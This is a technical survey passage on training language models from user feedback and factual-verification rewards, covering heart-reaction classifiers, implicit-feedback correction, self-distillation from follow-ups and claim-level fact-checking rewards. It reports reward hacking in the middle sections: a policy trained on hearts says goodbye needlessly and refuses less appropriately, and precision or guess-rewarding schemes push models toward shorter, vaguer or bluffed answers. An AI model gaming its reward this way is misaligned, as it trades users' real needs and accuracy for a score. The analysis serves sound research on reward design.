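*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used heart reactions to train a version of Meta's chatbot. Users leave a heart by pressing and holding a message, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. This is a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it.

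The team trained a classifier, P[Love], on 1 million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the response and a yes/no label. Because hearts were rare, the team oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the data.

Each of these examples contains a single response, whereas Bradley-Terry training compares two responses to the same prompt. The classifier may therefore credit a response for a heart that a cheerful user would have given anyway. The team measured the effect of training without comparisons by splitting up the pairs in a public preference dataset. A reward model trained on the separate responses was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the intact pairs.

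P[Love] was very good at predicting how users would receive new models. When the team used it to score ten past versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, and a score can stop being a good predictor once a policy optimises it.

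The next step was to train three policies, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their training objectives all put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and differed only in the weight on P[Love].

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
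| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live gains are relative to a base rate of 0.1%, so a 28% increase brings the rate to 0.128%, or about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to about 19%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the corresponding live rates.

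The larger of the two losses in helpfulness is 0.25 points on a Bradley-Terry score, which implies that raters would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe the losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero.

Safety violations rose because users rarely give hearts to refusals, so P[Love] sometimes penalises appropriate refusals. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped. The team relied on the safety reward to compensate, but it did so only partly.

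The sign-offs are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The policy learned to say goodbye, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", whether or not the conversation was over. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to one user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a question. Many of the missing questions were probably routine offers of more help, but an assistant that ends conversations early has fewer chances to learn what the user wants.

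Han and colleagues caution that P[Love], used alone, would overweight a narrow dimension "mainly capturing positive tone", and they recommend using it alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. As a version of r_intent, P[Love] mostly measures whether the response was warm, which for many requests has little to do with whether the user got what they wanted.

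Another Meta team was even more cautious. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including hearts. They used only two, a thumbs up and a reply within ten minutes, and only to select training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators. They call user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and consider their use in reinforcement learning an open question. A reply within ten minutes is ambiguous, since users also reply to correct a bad answer.

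### Correcting for who reacts

A classifier like P[Love] treats a message without a heart as a negative example. Most of these messages went to users who were satisfied enough but didn't bother to react, and how often users react varies with the task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a chatty reply, however much they enjoyed it. This creates selection bias, because the positive examples are an unrepresentative sample of the responses users liked.

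They model a copy as the product of two hidden yes/no variables:

copied = liked × acts on it

A copied response is therefore one the user liked. An uncopied response belongs to one of three groups: the user liked it but wasn't in the habit of copying, disliked it and wasn't, or disliked it and would have copied a better one. If p is the probability that the user likes a response and t the probability that they act when they do, Bayes' rule gives

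P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 60 of 100 factual answers and 60 of 100 chatty replies, and they copy 80% of the liked factual answers but only 10% of the liked chatty replies.

| | Factual answers | Chatty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 60 | 60 |
| Copied | 48 | 6 |
| Not copied | 52 | 94 |
| Liked but not copied | 12 | 54 |
| P(liked, given not copied) | 0.23 | 0.57 |

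A reward model that treats every uncopied response as disliked learns a value of 0.48 for factual answers and 0.06 for chatty replies, an eightfold difference. A policy trained on it would tend to answer conversational messages with text that users are likely to copy. With the correction, each uncopied factual answer counts as 0.23 of a positive example and 0.77 of a negative one, so the estimated number of liked answers per 100 is 48 + 52 × 0.23, or about 60. Each uncopied chatty reply counts as 0.57 of a positive example, which gives 6 + 94 × 0.57, also about 60.

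In practice, the designer knows neither p nor t. Wang and colleagues train two small networks on top of a frozen language model, one to estimate p and the other to estimate t, and alternate between updating the networks and recalculating the group probabilities. They prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct.

That condition is hard to meet. A copying rate of 48% could mean that 60% of users like an answer and 80% of those copy it, or that 80% like it and 60% of those copy it. The formulas treat the two networks symmetrically, so a designer cannot tell from copying data alone which explanation is right, and would want outside information, such as a small satisfaction survey, to choose between them.

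The experiments are encouraging, but they used simulated reactions. The team took three public datasets with known ratings and hid most of the labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the reward model accounts for. Treating unlabelled responses as disliked gave an R² of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three datasets. The correction raised these to 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79, while the best existing methods reached 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the corrected reward, and 92.6% of its responses to the adversarial prompts in HarmBench were safe, compared with 83.8% for a policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

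In the simulation, the chance of a reaction depended only on the response's rating, so the experiment didn't reproduce the difference between factual answers and chat that motivates the method. The team varied the share of liked responses that drew a reaction from 10% to 90%, but hearts are far rarer. If users like half of all messages and put hearts on 0.1% of all messages, only 0.2% of liked messages get one. The method works from the prompt and the response, so it can't directly correct for some people reacting more often than others.

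Using signals that every reader leaves would avoid part of the problem. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. Adding these signals to a predictor of which of two answers a worker preferred raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. The real gain may be smaller, because the team chose features using all the data, including the parts it later tested on. The workers also picked topics they knew little about, so their preferences are weak evidence of whether an answer is factually accurate.

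### Re-scoring a response after the user replies

A written follow-up contains much more information than a heart reaction, and language models can already interpret it. If a user says an answer was too long, a model will usually write a shorter one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) turns this ability into a training signal. After the user's next message arrives, the model scores its earlier response again with that message in its context.

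Let x be the conversation up to the response, y the response, and o the user's next message. The advantage of the i-th token, y_i, is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where y_<i stands for the tokens before it. Both probabilities come from the same model. For the top one, the prompt also contains o, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer. Training reinforces tokens that become more likely with hindsight and discourages those that become less likely. The method, called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), needs no reward model and no new responses.

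In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.7 before the model saw the complaint and 0.1 after. The comma's advantage is log(0.1 / 0.7), or −1.95. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.85, its advantage is +0.06. Training then discourages the unwanted explanation but barely changes the answer, whereas GRPO with a single reward for the whole response would have made "YES" less likely too.

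Follow-ups unrelated to the response mostly have little effect on training. In one example, a user asked for an email draft and then for 27 times 4, and the advantages were close to zero throughout. This matters because many real messages change the subject.

The team trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback. These yielded about 50,000 sets of context, response and follow-up. Older OpenAI models had written the responses, so the trained models were learning from reactions to someone else's answers. The scores before and after training for the two Qwen3 models were:

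| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult maths and code | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

Only the smaller model's score on difficult maths and code clearly declined. The other two models, both versions of Olmo 3, gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark. Training the larger Qwen model on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead raised its AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered its score on difficult maths and code to 13.4. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed after training on WildFeedback (36.6% before and 36.5% after), so learning from follow-ups made it better at doing what it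 was asked but not more truthful.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect SDPO to serve users. Suppose the user has a hidden reward r. The first assumption is that users favour next messages that lead to a more rewarding conversation:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

The second is that the model takes account of the message exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

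π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

The advantage of the whole response, averaged over the messages o the user might send, then equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y). Here r(x, y) is the average reward over those messages, and Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the messages users would send if they ignored the response.

The team calls these assumptions idealised. Even if they hold, the derivation doesn't guarantee that training on follow-ups increases r, because Z depends on the response and can cancel the reward. For example, if a response is worth 5 to the user whatever they say next, log Z is also 5 and the advantage is zero. The derivation still helps explain why follow-ups carry information about r.

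### Whether corrections lead to better answers

Liu and colleagues doubted that the content of complaints helps much. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one using the complaint and one from scratch. A reward model given the complaint preferred the answer that used it 48% of the time, while one not given the complaint did so 19% of the time. Training on WildChat answers gave mixed results. A 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model trained on answers that used the complaints scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, than one trained on answers written from scratch (6.86 against 6.38). It scored lower on WildBench, which has longer requests from real users (23.4 against 28.0).

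Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in some code, and had models revise the answers with and without a simulated user's correction. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the correction and 86.3% without it. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. The team then took the cases where Gemini had fixed the error only with the correction, and asked a stronger Gemini model which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the error only 54.6% of the time, which suggests that judges have trouble seeing the errors that similar models have trouble finding on their own.

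This is convincing for planted errors. The team reports a similar pattern in real conversations, where corrections raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89%. Those figures deserve less weight because the automatic test of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed poorly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two studies are compatible. If a judge isn't given the user's follow-up, its reward can favour the answer that ignored the user. A designer can avoid this by adding the user's correction to the judge's checklist.

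Jin and colleagues use users' corrections to create training data. Their model rewrites the unsatisfactory response based on the user's follow-up message, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also give the model a summary of the user's long-term preferences, so it can learn to include statistics for a user who likes them without including them for everyone. In a test on mathematical reasoning, this kind of training raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

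### Cost, noise and mistaken users

| Method | Cost | Main source of noise | If the user is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart classifier | A deployed product, a million examples and a full training run | Hearts are rare and follow tone and timing | Hearts on pleasing falsehoods raise the score of similar answers |
| Bias-corrected copies | Usage logs and two small networks | Liking and the habit of copying are hard to separate | A copied falsehood counts as a certain positive |
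| Rewrites guided by follow-ups | A new response for each complaint, plus filtering | Misread messages and personal tastes | The rewrite may adopt the mistake |
| Self-distillation | One more pass over each logged response | The model may misread the follow-up | Training may discourage the correct words |

Self-distillation is the least resource-intensive way to use written follow-ups and gives the most precise signal, but it is also the most directly exposed to users' mistakes. Suppose a response gives the right year for the opening of a bridge, and the user replies with a wrong one. If the model accepts the correction, the probability of the right year might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, giving that token an advantage of −1.10. If the model doesn't accept it, the probability stays at 0.9 and the advantage is zero. The damage therefore depends on how readily the model accepts false corrections,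 and preference training already tends to make models agreeable. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback.

Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. This filter should catch some harmful follow-ups, but it won't catch this one if the reward model can't distinguish the correct year from the wrong one. Their mathematics experiment didn't test this problem, because the simulated users complained only about solutions that human annotators had marked as wrong.

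Users know what they want better than they know the facts, so a designer can use their follow-up messages to set the requirements for r_intent and send any factual dispute to a verifier. Some messages need to be split first. For example, "shorter, and it opened in 1932" contains a preference to follow and a claim to check.

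## Building a reward from fact-checking

A verifier is a model or procedure that decides whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim. It can check a user's claim, such as that a bridge opened in 1932, but computing r_fact requires checking the policy's claims too. That check has to be fast because training can't continue until every new response has a score.

### From a biography to a score

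Most factual rewards build on the same claim-by-claim procedure. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write short biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (statements with one piece of information each) and checked these against Wikipedia. The resulting score is factual precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims

They split the text into individual facts because sentences are too coarse to fact-check. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

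Suppose the policy writes this biography of an invented engineer:

> Ines Marlow was a Scottish engineer, born in Leith in 1881. She designed the Arden Bridge, which opened in 1932, and won a gold medal for it. Her bridges have a quiet elegance. She taught in Glasgow and died in 1950.

An extractor finds ten claims, and the verifier compares each one with an encyclopedia article about Marlow.

| Claims | Evidence in the article | Verdict |
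|---|---|---|
| She was Scottish; an engineer; born in Leith; born in 1881 | Matches all four | 4 supported |
| She designed the Arden Bridge | Matches | 1 supported |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Gives 1931 | 1 contradicted |
| She won a gold medal for it | None | 1 unsettled |
| Her bridges have a quiet elegance | None | 1 unsettled |
| She taught in Glasgow; she died in 1950 | Matches both | 2 supported |

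Seven of the ten claims have support, so the score is 0.7. FActScore treats the wrong date and the missing medal alike and gives every claim the same weight.

Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to do this by hand. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. An automated version came within 2% of the human scores. But that 2% is the error in a model's average over many biographies, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Training uses the score of each response, which can be much further off.

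Biographies also suit this procedure unusually well, because nearly every sentence can be checked. Most chat responses also contain advice, opinions or examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace "she" with "Ines Marlow". Each claim then becomes a Google query, and the verifier judges the claim from the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Human raters preferred these claims to those of SAFE, an earlier extension of FActScore, in 93% of comparisons.

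In the Marlow biography, VeriScore would ignore the remark about elegance. That leaves seven supported claims out of nine, for a precision of 0.78. (It would also keep some details together, such as the place and year of birth, but leaving them separate makes the two scores easier to compare.)

### Why precision has no matching measure of recall

If the policy deletes everything after the first sentence of the biography, all four remaining claims are correct and precision rises to 1. A reward based on precision alone therefore gives the policy an incentive to say less.

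The obvious remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the relevant facts that the response includes. Recall is harder to compute than precision. The denominator for precision is the number of claims in the response, which is easy to count, but for recall it is the number of facts that a good answer would contain, and nobody has a list of those for an open question. A long article about Marlow might contain hundreds of facts, most of which the user doesn't want.

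VeriScore substitutes a target number of claims, K:

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the models they compared produced for prompts of the same type. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, running the procedure with GPT-5, but it counts only supported claims when setting K, which makes the target easier to reach. VeriScore combines precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. With K at 12, the full biography has a recall of 7/12, or 0.58, and an F1 of 0.67. The first sentence alone has a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5, so the fuller answer now scores higher despite its errors.

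This measures quantity, though, and any true claim counts toward it. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A precise and detailed answer can still fail to address the question, which is one reason r_fact can't replace r_intent.

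### Checking the whole response at once

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores the response as a whole rather than claim by claim. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 0 if a verifier finds any contradiction between the response and the evidence, and 1 otherwise.

The team collects the evidence before training. For each prompt, it searches Google using the text of an existing response, saves up to ten web pages, and discards the prompt if it finds fewer than three. During training, a keyword-matching algorithm called BM25 selects the eight saved passages that best match the policy's new response. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then gives one verdict based on the prompt, the response and the passages. Under its instructions, neither leaving information out nor adding information absent from the passages counts as an error.

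The Marlow biography gets 0 because of the date. If the policy changes 1932 to 1931, the biography gets 1, even with the medal claim still in it. The first sentence alone also gets 1, so Binary RAR protects against short answers no better than precision does. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty for that protection.

The pages are saved in advance, using a search based on one existing response, so they may not cover new claims the policy makes later. If the policy adds that Marlow married a rival engineer, the saved pages may contain nothing about her marriage. The team accepts this risk, reasoning that some relevant pages will usually be enough to expose an incorrect response.

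### Contradicted claims and unsupported ones

When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% and contradicted only 2.8%. The other 42% were inconclusive, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", while Binary RAR penalises only contradictions. The two rewards therefore treat a large share of a policy's claims differently.

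For a 20-claim response with this mix, precision averages 0.55, but on average 97% of the claims are not contradicted. If a single contradicted claim fails the whole response, it would pass 57% of the time (0.972^20), assuming contradictions occur independently.

| | Precision | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds nothing relevant | Reward is 0 | Reward is 1 |
| A true claim that no page mentions | Lowers the reward | No effect |
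| An invented claim that no page mentions | Lowers the reward | No effect |

If retrieval fails completely, it does little harm under either rule, because every response in a GRPO group then gets the same factual reward. Partial failure is worse. Precision then favours facts that are easy to look up over equally true ones that aren't, and the policy learns to write about whatever is well documented. Under Binary RAR, the policy can invent details without penalty if they are too obscure for any saved page to contradict.

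Whether to count a claim as false when the evidence doesn't mention it depends on how complete the evidence is. If a thorough article lists Marlow's awards and doesn't include a gold medal, she probably didn't win one. Min and colleagues accepted this reasoning. In a sample of 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, 23% were marked that way because a page didn't mention something it would have mentioned if it were true. But another 10% were annotation errors, typically because the information was on a page other than the person's own. A claim's absence from a handful of search snippets is much weaker evidence that it is false.

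### Preparing the evidence before training

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does all its searching beforehand. Its method, KLCF, developed at Baidu, also partly addresses the recall problem.

The team first samples eight answers to each training question from the base model, the pretrained model from which the policy starts. It extracts their claims and checks each one against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor details, become a checklist of facts. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average question yielded 38 supported claims and a checklist of 11. The team also trains a truthfulness model on the supported and refuted claims. This model scores a claim from 0 to 1 without using any evidence.

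During training, another model compares the policy's response with the checklist and marks each item as consistent, contradictory or missing:

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

If a response agrees with six of 11 checklist items, contradicts one and omits four, its recall is 0.55 and its precision 0.86. The truthfulness model scores every claim in the response, including those the checklist doesn't cover, and the average score is a third component of the reward.

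The checklist sets the denominator for recall, but it contains only facts that the base model stated correctly in at least one of eight attempts. A fact that appeared in none of them can't raise recall, however important it is. Li and colleagues describe this as deliberate, because KLCF is meant to make a model express what it already knows, not to teach it new facts. They acknowledge that limiting the checklist to what the model knows could reinforce its mistakes, so they first check the claims against Wikipedia.

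Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, use a snapshot of Wikipedia to reward individual sentences, including those in the model's reasoning. In their method, CorVer, a small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and an index counts how often their words occur near each other in the snapshot. The sentence earns −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19, and 0.1 for 20 or more. It also earns 0 if the small model finds no usable pair. CorVer adds these amounts to a reward for getting the final answer right, and applies each one only to the words of its own sentence.

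The count doesn't take into account the relation between subject and object, so "Ines Marlow designed the Arden Bridge" and "Ines Marlow demolished the Arden Bridge" score the same. It works to the extent that false sentences tend to link things that seldom appear together. In a manual audit of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero, which are penalised most heavily, were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more, which are rewarded.

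Fan and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning itself became more factual. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the factual precision of the reasoning rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%, while average accuracy on five sets of factual questions rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. These sentence-level rewards seem to improve models' final answers more than the factuality of their reasoning.

### What the checks cost

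The searches and computation needed to check each response add up quickly during training. KLCF's training configuration uses 64 prompts per step with eight responses to each, or 512 responses in all. In a comparison of rewards, FActScore needed about 52 searches per response, which would mean more than 26,000 searches per training step. VeriScore needed fewer searches but had to process about 334,000 tokens to check a single response, compared with about 1,450 for KLCF.

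| Reward | Compared with | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel VeriScore | Original VeriScore | Under 5 seconds per response, down from about 2 minutes |
| Binary RAR | VeriScore used as a reward | 2 to 4 times the throughput |
| KLCF | FActScore used as a reward | 127 seconds per training step, down from 1,056 |
| CorVer | Four other factual training methods | Whole training run 5.5 to 10.4 times shorter |

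These figures come from different hardware and different baselines, so they don't rank the methods against one another.

The original VeriScore works through a response largely in sequence. The faster version, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, sends all the sentences to the extractor in one batch, runs the searches simultaneously, and then has a pool of 70-billion-parameter Llama models verify all the claims in parallel. This shortens the wait, but most of the computation remains. *VeriFastScore*, by Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, reduces the computation by training an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all of a response's claims at once.

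Binary RAR saves effort in a similar way, since its verifier reads the evidence once per response instead of once per claim.

KLCF's figures cover only the reward calculation. Generating the responses and updating the policy take another 85 seconds per step, so a whole step takes 212 seconds instead of 1,141, which is 5.4 times faster. Preparation takes about 20 hours, but the 929 seconds saved per step make up for that elapsed time after 78 steps, and the team can reuse the checklists in later runs. Training on new questions requires new checklists, however, while a live search can handle any question.

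### How verifier errors distort the reward

All of these rewards depend on verdicts that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of false claims (its false-positive rate, a) and rejects 10% of true ones (its false-negative rate, b). If p is the real precision of a response, its expected score is

p · (1 − b) + (1 − p) · a

For a response with 20 claims, this gives:

| True claims | Real precision | Expected score | Chance that all 20 claims pass |
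|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 12% |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.6% |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Under 0.01% |

The verifier scores good answers too low and bad ones too high, which shrinks the gap between the best and worst answers in the table from 0.50 to 0.35. The smaller gap alone matters little in GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.

Random variation is more harmful. With these error rates, and assuming independent mistakes, a flawless answer scores lower than one with two false claims 16% of the time and ties with it another 16%. So in almost a third of such comparisons, the reward either trains the policy toward the worse answer or favors neither.

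The last column shows what happens if the reward depends on every claim passing. A flawless 20-claim answer would earn it only 12% of the time, compared with 59% for a flawless five-claim answer, so verifier error alone would train the policy to write shorter answers.

An all-or-nothing reward therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms, which is a good argument for Binary RAR's focus on clear contradictions. If the verifier wrongly reports a contradiction for only 1% of true claims, an answer with 20 true claims passes 82% of the time. If it also catches 80% of false claims, a 20-claim answer with two false ones passes about 3% of the time. But catching 80% requires evidence that contradicts most false claims, and Song and colleagues' figures suggest that search results often won't provide it.

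Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones, as they are when extracting intent. A verifier that is too strict about one subject does limited harm, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. But if the verifier accepts "she won several awards" more readily than "she won a gold medal in 1933", it will push the policy toward vague claims on every subject.

A verifier's published accuracy can also make it look more reliable than it is. KLCF's truthfulness model for the 14-billion-parameter policy was right about 83% of the time on a test set in which half the claims were true. In the data from which the team built its training set, supported claims outnumbered refuted ones by about 21 to one. If the policy's claims have that mix, and the model is equally likely to misjudge true and false claims, only about one in five of the claims it marks as false is actually false. KLCF uses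 the model's score instead of a yes/no verdict, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

One response is to train a better verifier. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to search for evidence and then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A correct "supported" or "refuted" label earns full credit if the model also identifies all the reference evidence, half credit if it finds more than half of it, and no label credit otherwise. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses. The training improved label accuracy by up to 22%.

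In that study, a model's low-confidence verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" were often wrong, which suggests that a designer could discount them. But confidence isn't a dependable guide, because the larger models were overconfident. They also tended to avoid the "not enough information" label, even though Song and colleagues' human checkers judged 42% of claims inconclusive.

### Weighting a verdict by its dependence on evidence

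A verifier may accept a claim because it sounds plausible, without finding evidence for it. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2026) tests for this by deleting the most relevant piece of evidence and running the verifier again. If the verdict hardly changes, it probably didn't depend on that evidence, so FARCA gives the verdict less influence on training.

A language model first extracts the claims from the policy's reasoning and records which words each one came from. The verifier gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1, which FARCA converts to r = 2h − 1, so that r runs from −1 to 1. It then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and calculates a new score, r′. The size of the change determines the weight:

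w = σ((|r − r′| − 0.16) / 0.2)

The value 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. The advantage for the words of that claim becomes

(1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

where A is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response. A high weight lets the factual verdict take over, and a low one leaves the advantage closer to A.

Suppose a good response, with an advantage of 1, includes the claim that the Arden Bridge opened in 1932. The verifier gives the claim a support score of 0.1, so r is −0.8. If removing the sentence with the correct date raises the support score to 0.5, r′ is 0, the change is 0.8 and the weight is 0.96. The advantage for the claim's words drops to −0.73, so training discourages the false date while still reinforcing the rest of the response. If the removal raises the support score only to 0.12, the weight is 0.35 and the advantage is 0.36, so training still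 reinforces the claim, though less strongly.

This also partly separates contradicted claims from unsupported ones. Both get low support scores, but a contradiction usually depends on a particular sentence, while a claim that no sentence mentions will score about the same whichever sentence FARCA removes. The separation is incomplete because the weight never falls below 0.31, even when the verdict doesn't change at all. The test can also underrate a sound verdict if, for example, two sentences both give the bridge's opening date, because removing one of them changes little.

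In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues compared the verdicts of three verifiers with human judgements. For all three, the more a verdict depended on the key evidence, the more likely it was to be correct.

FARCA produced modest gains on four hallucination benchmarks when Xie and colleagues used it to train two 3-billion-parameter models. The Qwen model averaged 17.9 before training, 23.2 after GRPO with rewards only for format and correct answers, 23.6 with FaithRL (the strongest earlier method of factual training in the comparison) and 25.4 with FARCA. With every reliability weight set to 1, FARCA's average was 24.4, so the weights account for about one point. Spreading the factual signal across each whole sentence, instead of only the words of each claim, lowered the average by about the same amount. The Llama model averaged 2.2 points higher with FARCA than with FaithRL.

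Some of this gain may have another cause. FARCA also raised the Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to 84.5%, compared with 75.8% for ordinary GRPO. The maths examples in its training received only the standard reward, so it's hard to see why better handling of factual verdicts would help so much on maths. The training data included relevant Wikipedia passages for every question, so the experiments tested how FARCA handles verifier errors but not failed searches.

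## What to award for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

A designer still has to turn a verifier's verdicts into rewards. If a user asks when the Arden Bridge opened, the policy can give the right year, give a wrong year, or abstain by saying "I don't know". The rewards for these three outcomes determine how confident the policy must be before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

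### Why guessing pays

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that the policy's answer is right, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this scoring a guess earns more on average than "I don't know".

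Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some factual errors hard to avoid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead of guessing, but developers also want high benchmark scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

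Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how rewarding only right answers affects refusals. They trained four models on competition maths problems and tested them on problems with no answer, such as a word problem with a key number deleted. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of these problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models refused 1% of the time or less after training.

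The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. Three of the four models refused 73 to 90% of the unanswerable problems in the team's own test set, but the smallest barely changed. Accuracy on ordinary maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 on one small benchmark.

This reward gives nothing for refusing an answerable problem, but the policy can't always distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones. If u is the chance that a problem has no answer, and p is the chance that the policy answers correctly when there is one, refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u) · p. At u = 0.1, refusing earns more whenever p is below about 0.11, so the reward favors refusing very hard problems. At u = 0.5, refusing earns more unless p = 1. This may be why a half-and-half mix of answerable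 and unanswerable problems cut one model's accuracy on the answerable ones from about 55% to 45%. In another test, the models refused most of the unanswerable factual questions, but some of that may be excessive caution, since the team tested no answerable factual questions.

### A price for wrong answers

A more direct remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a right answer earn 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

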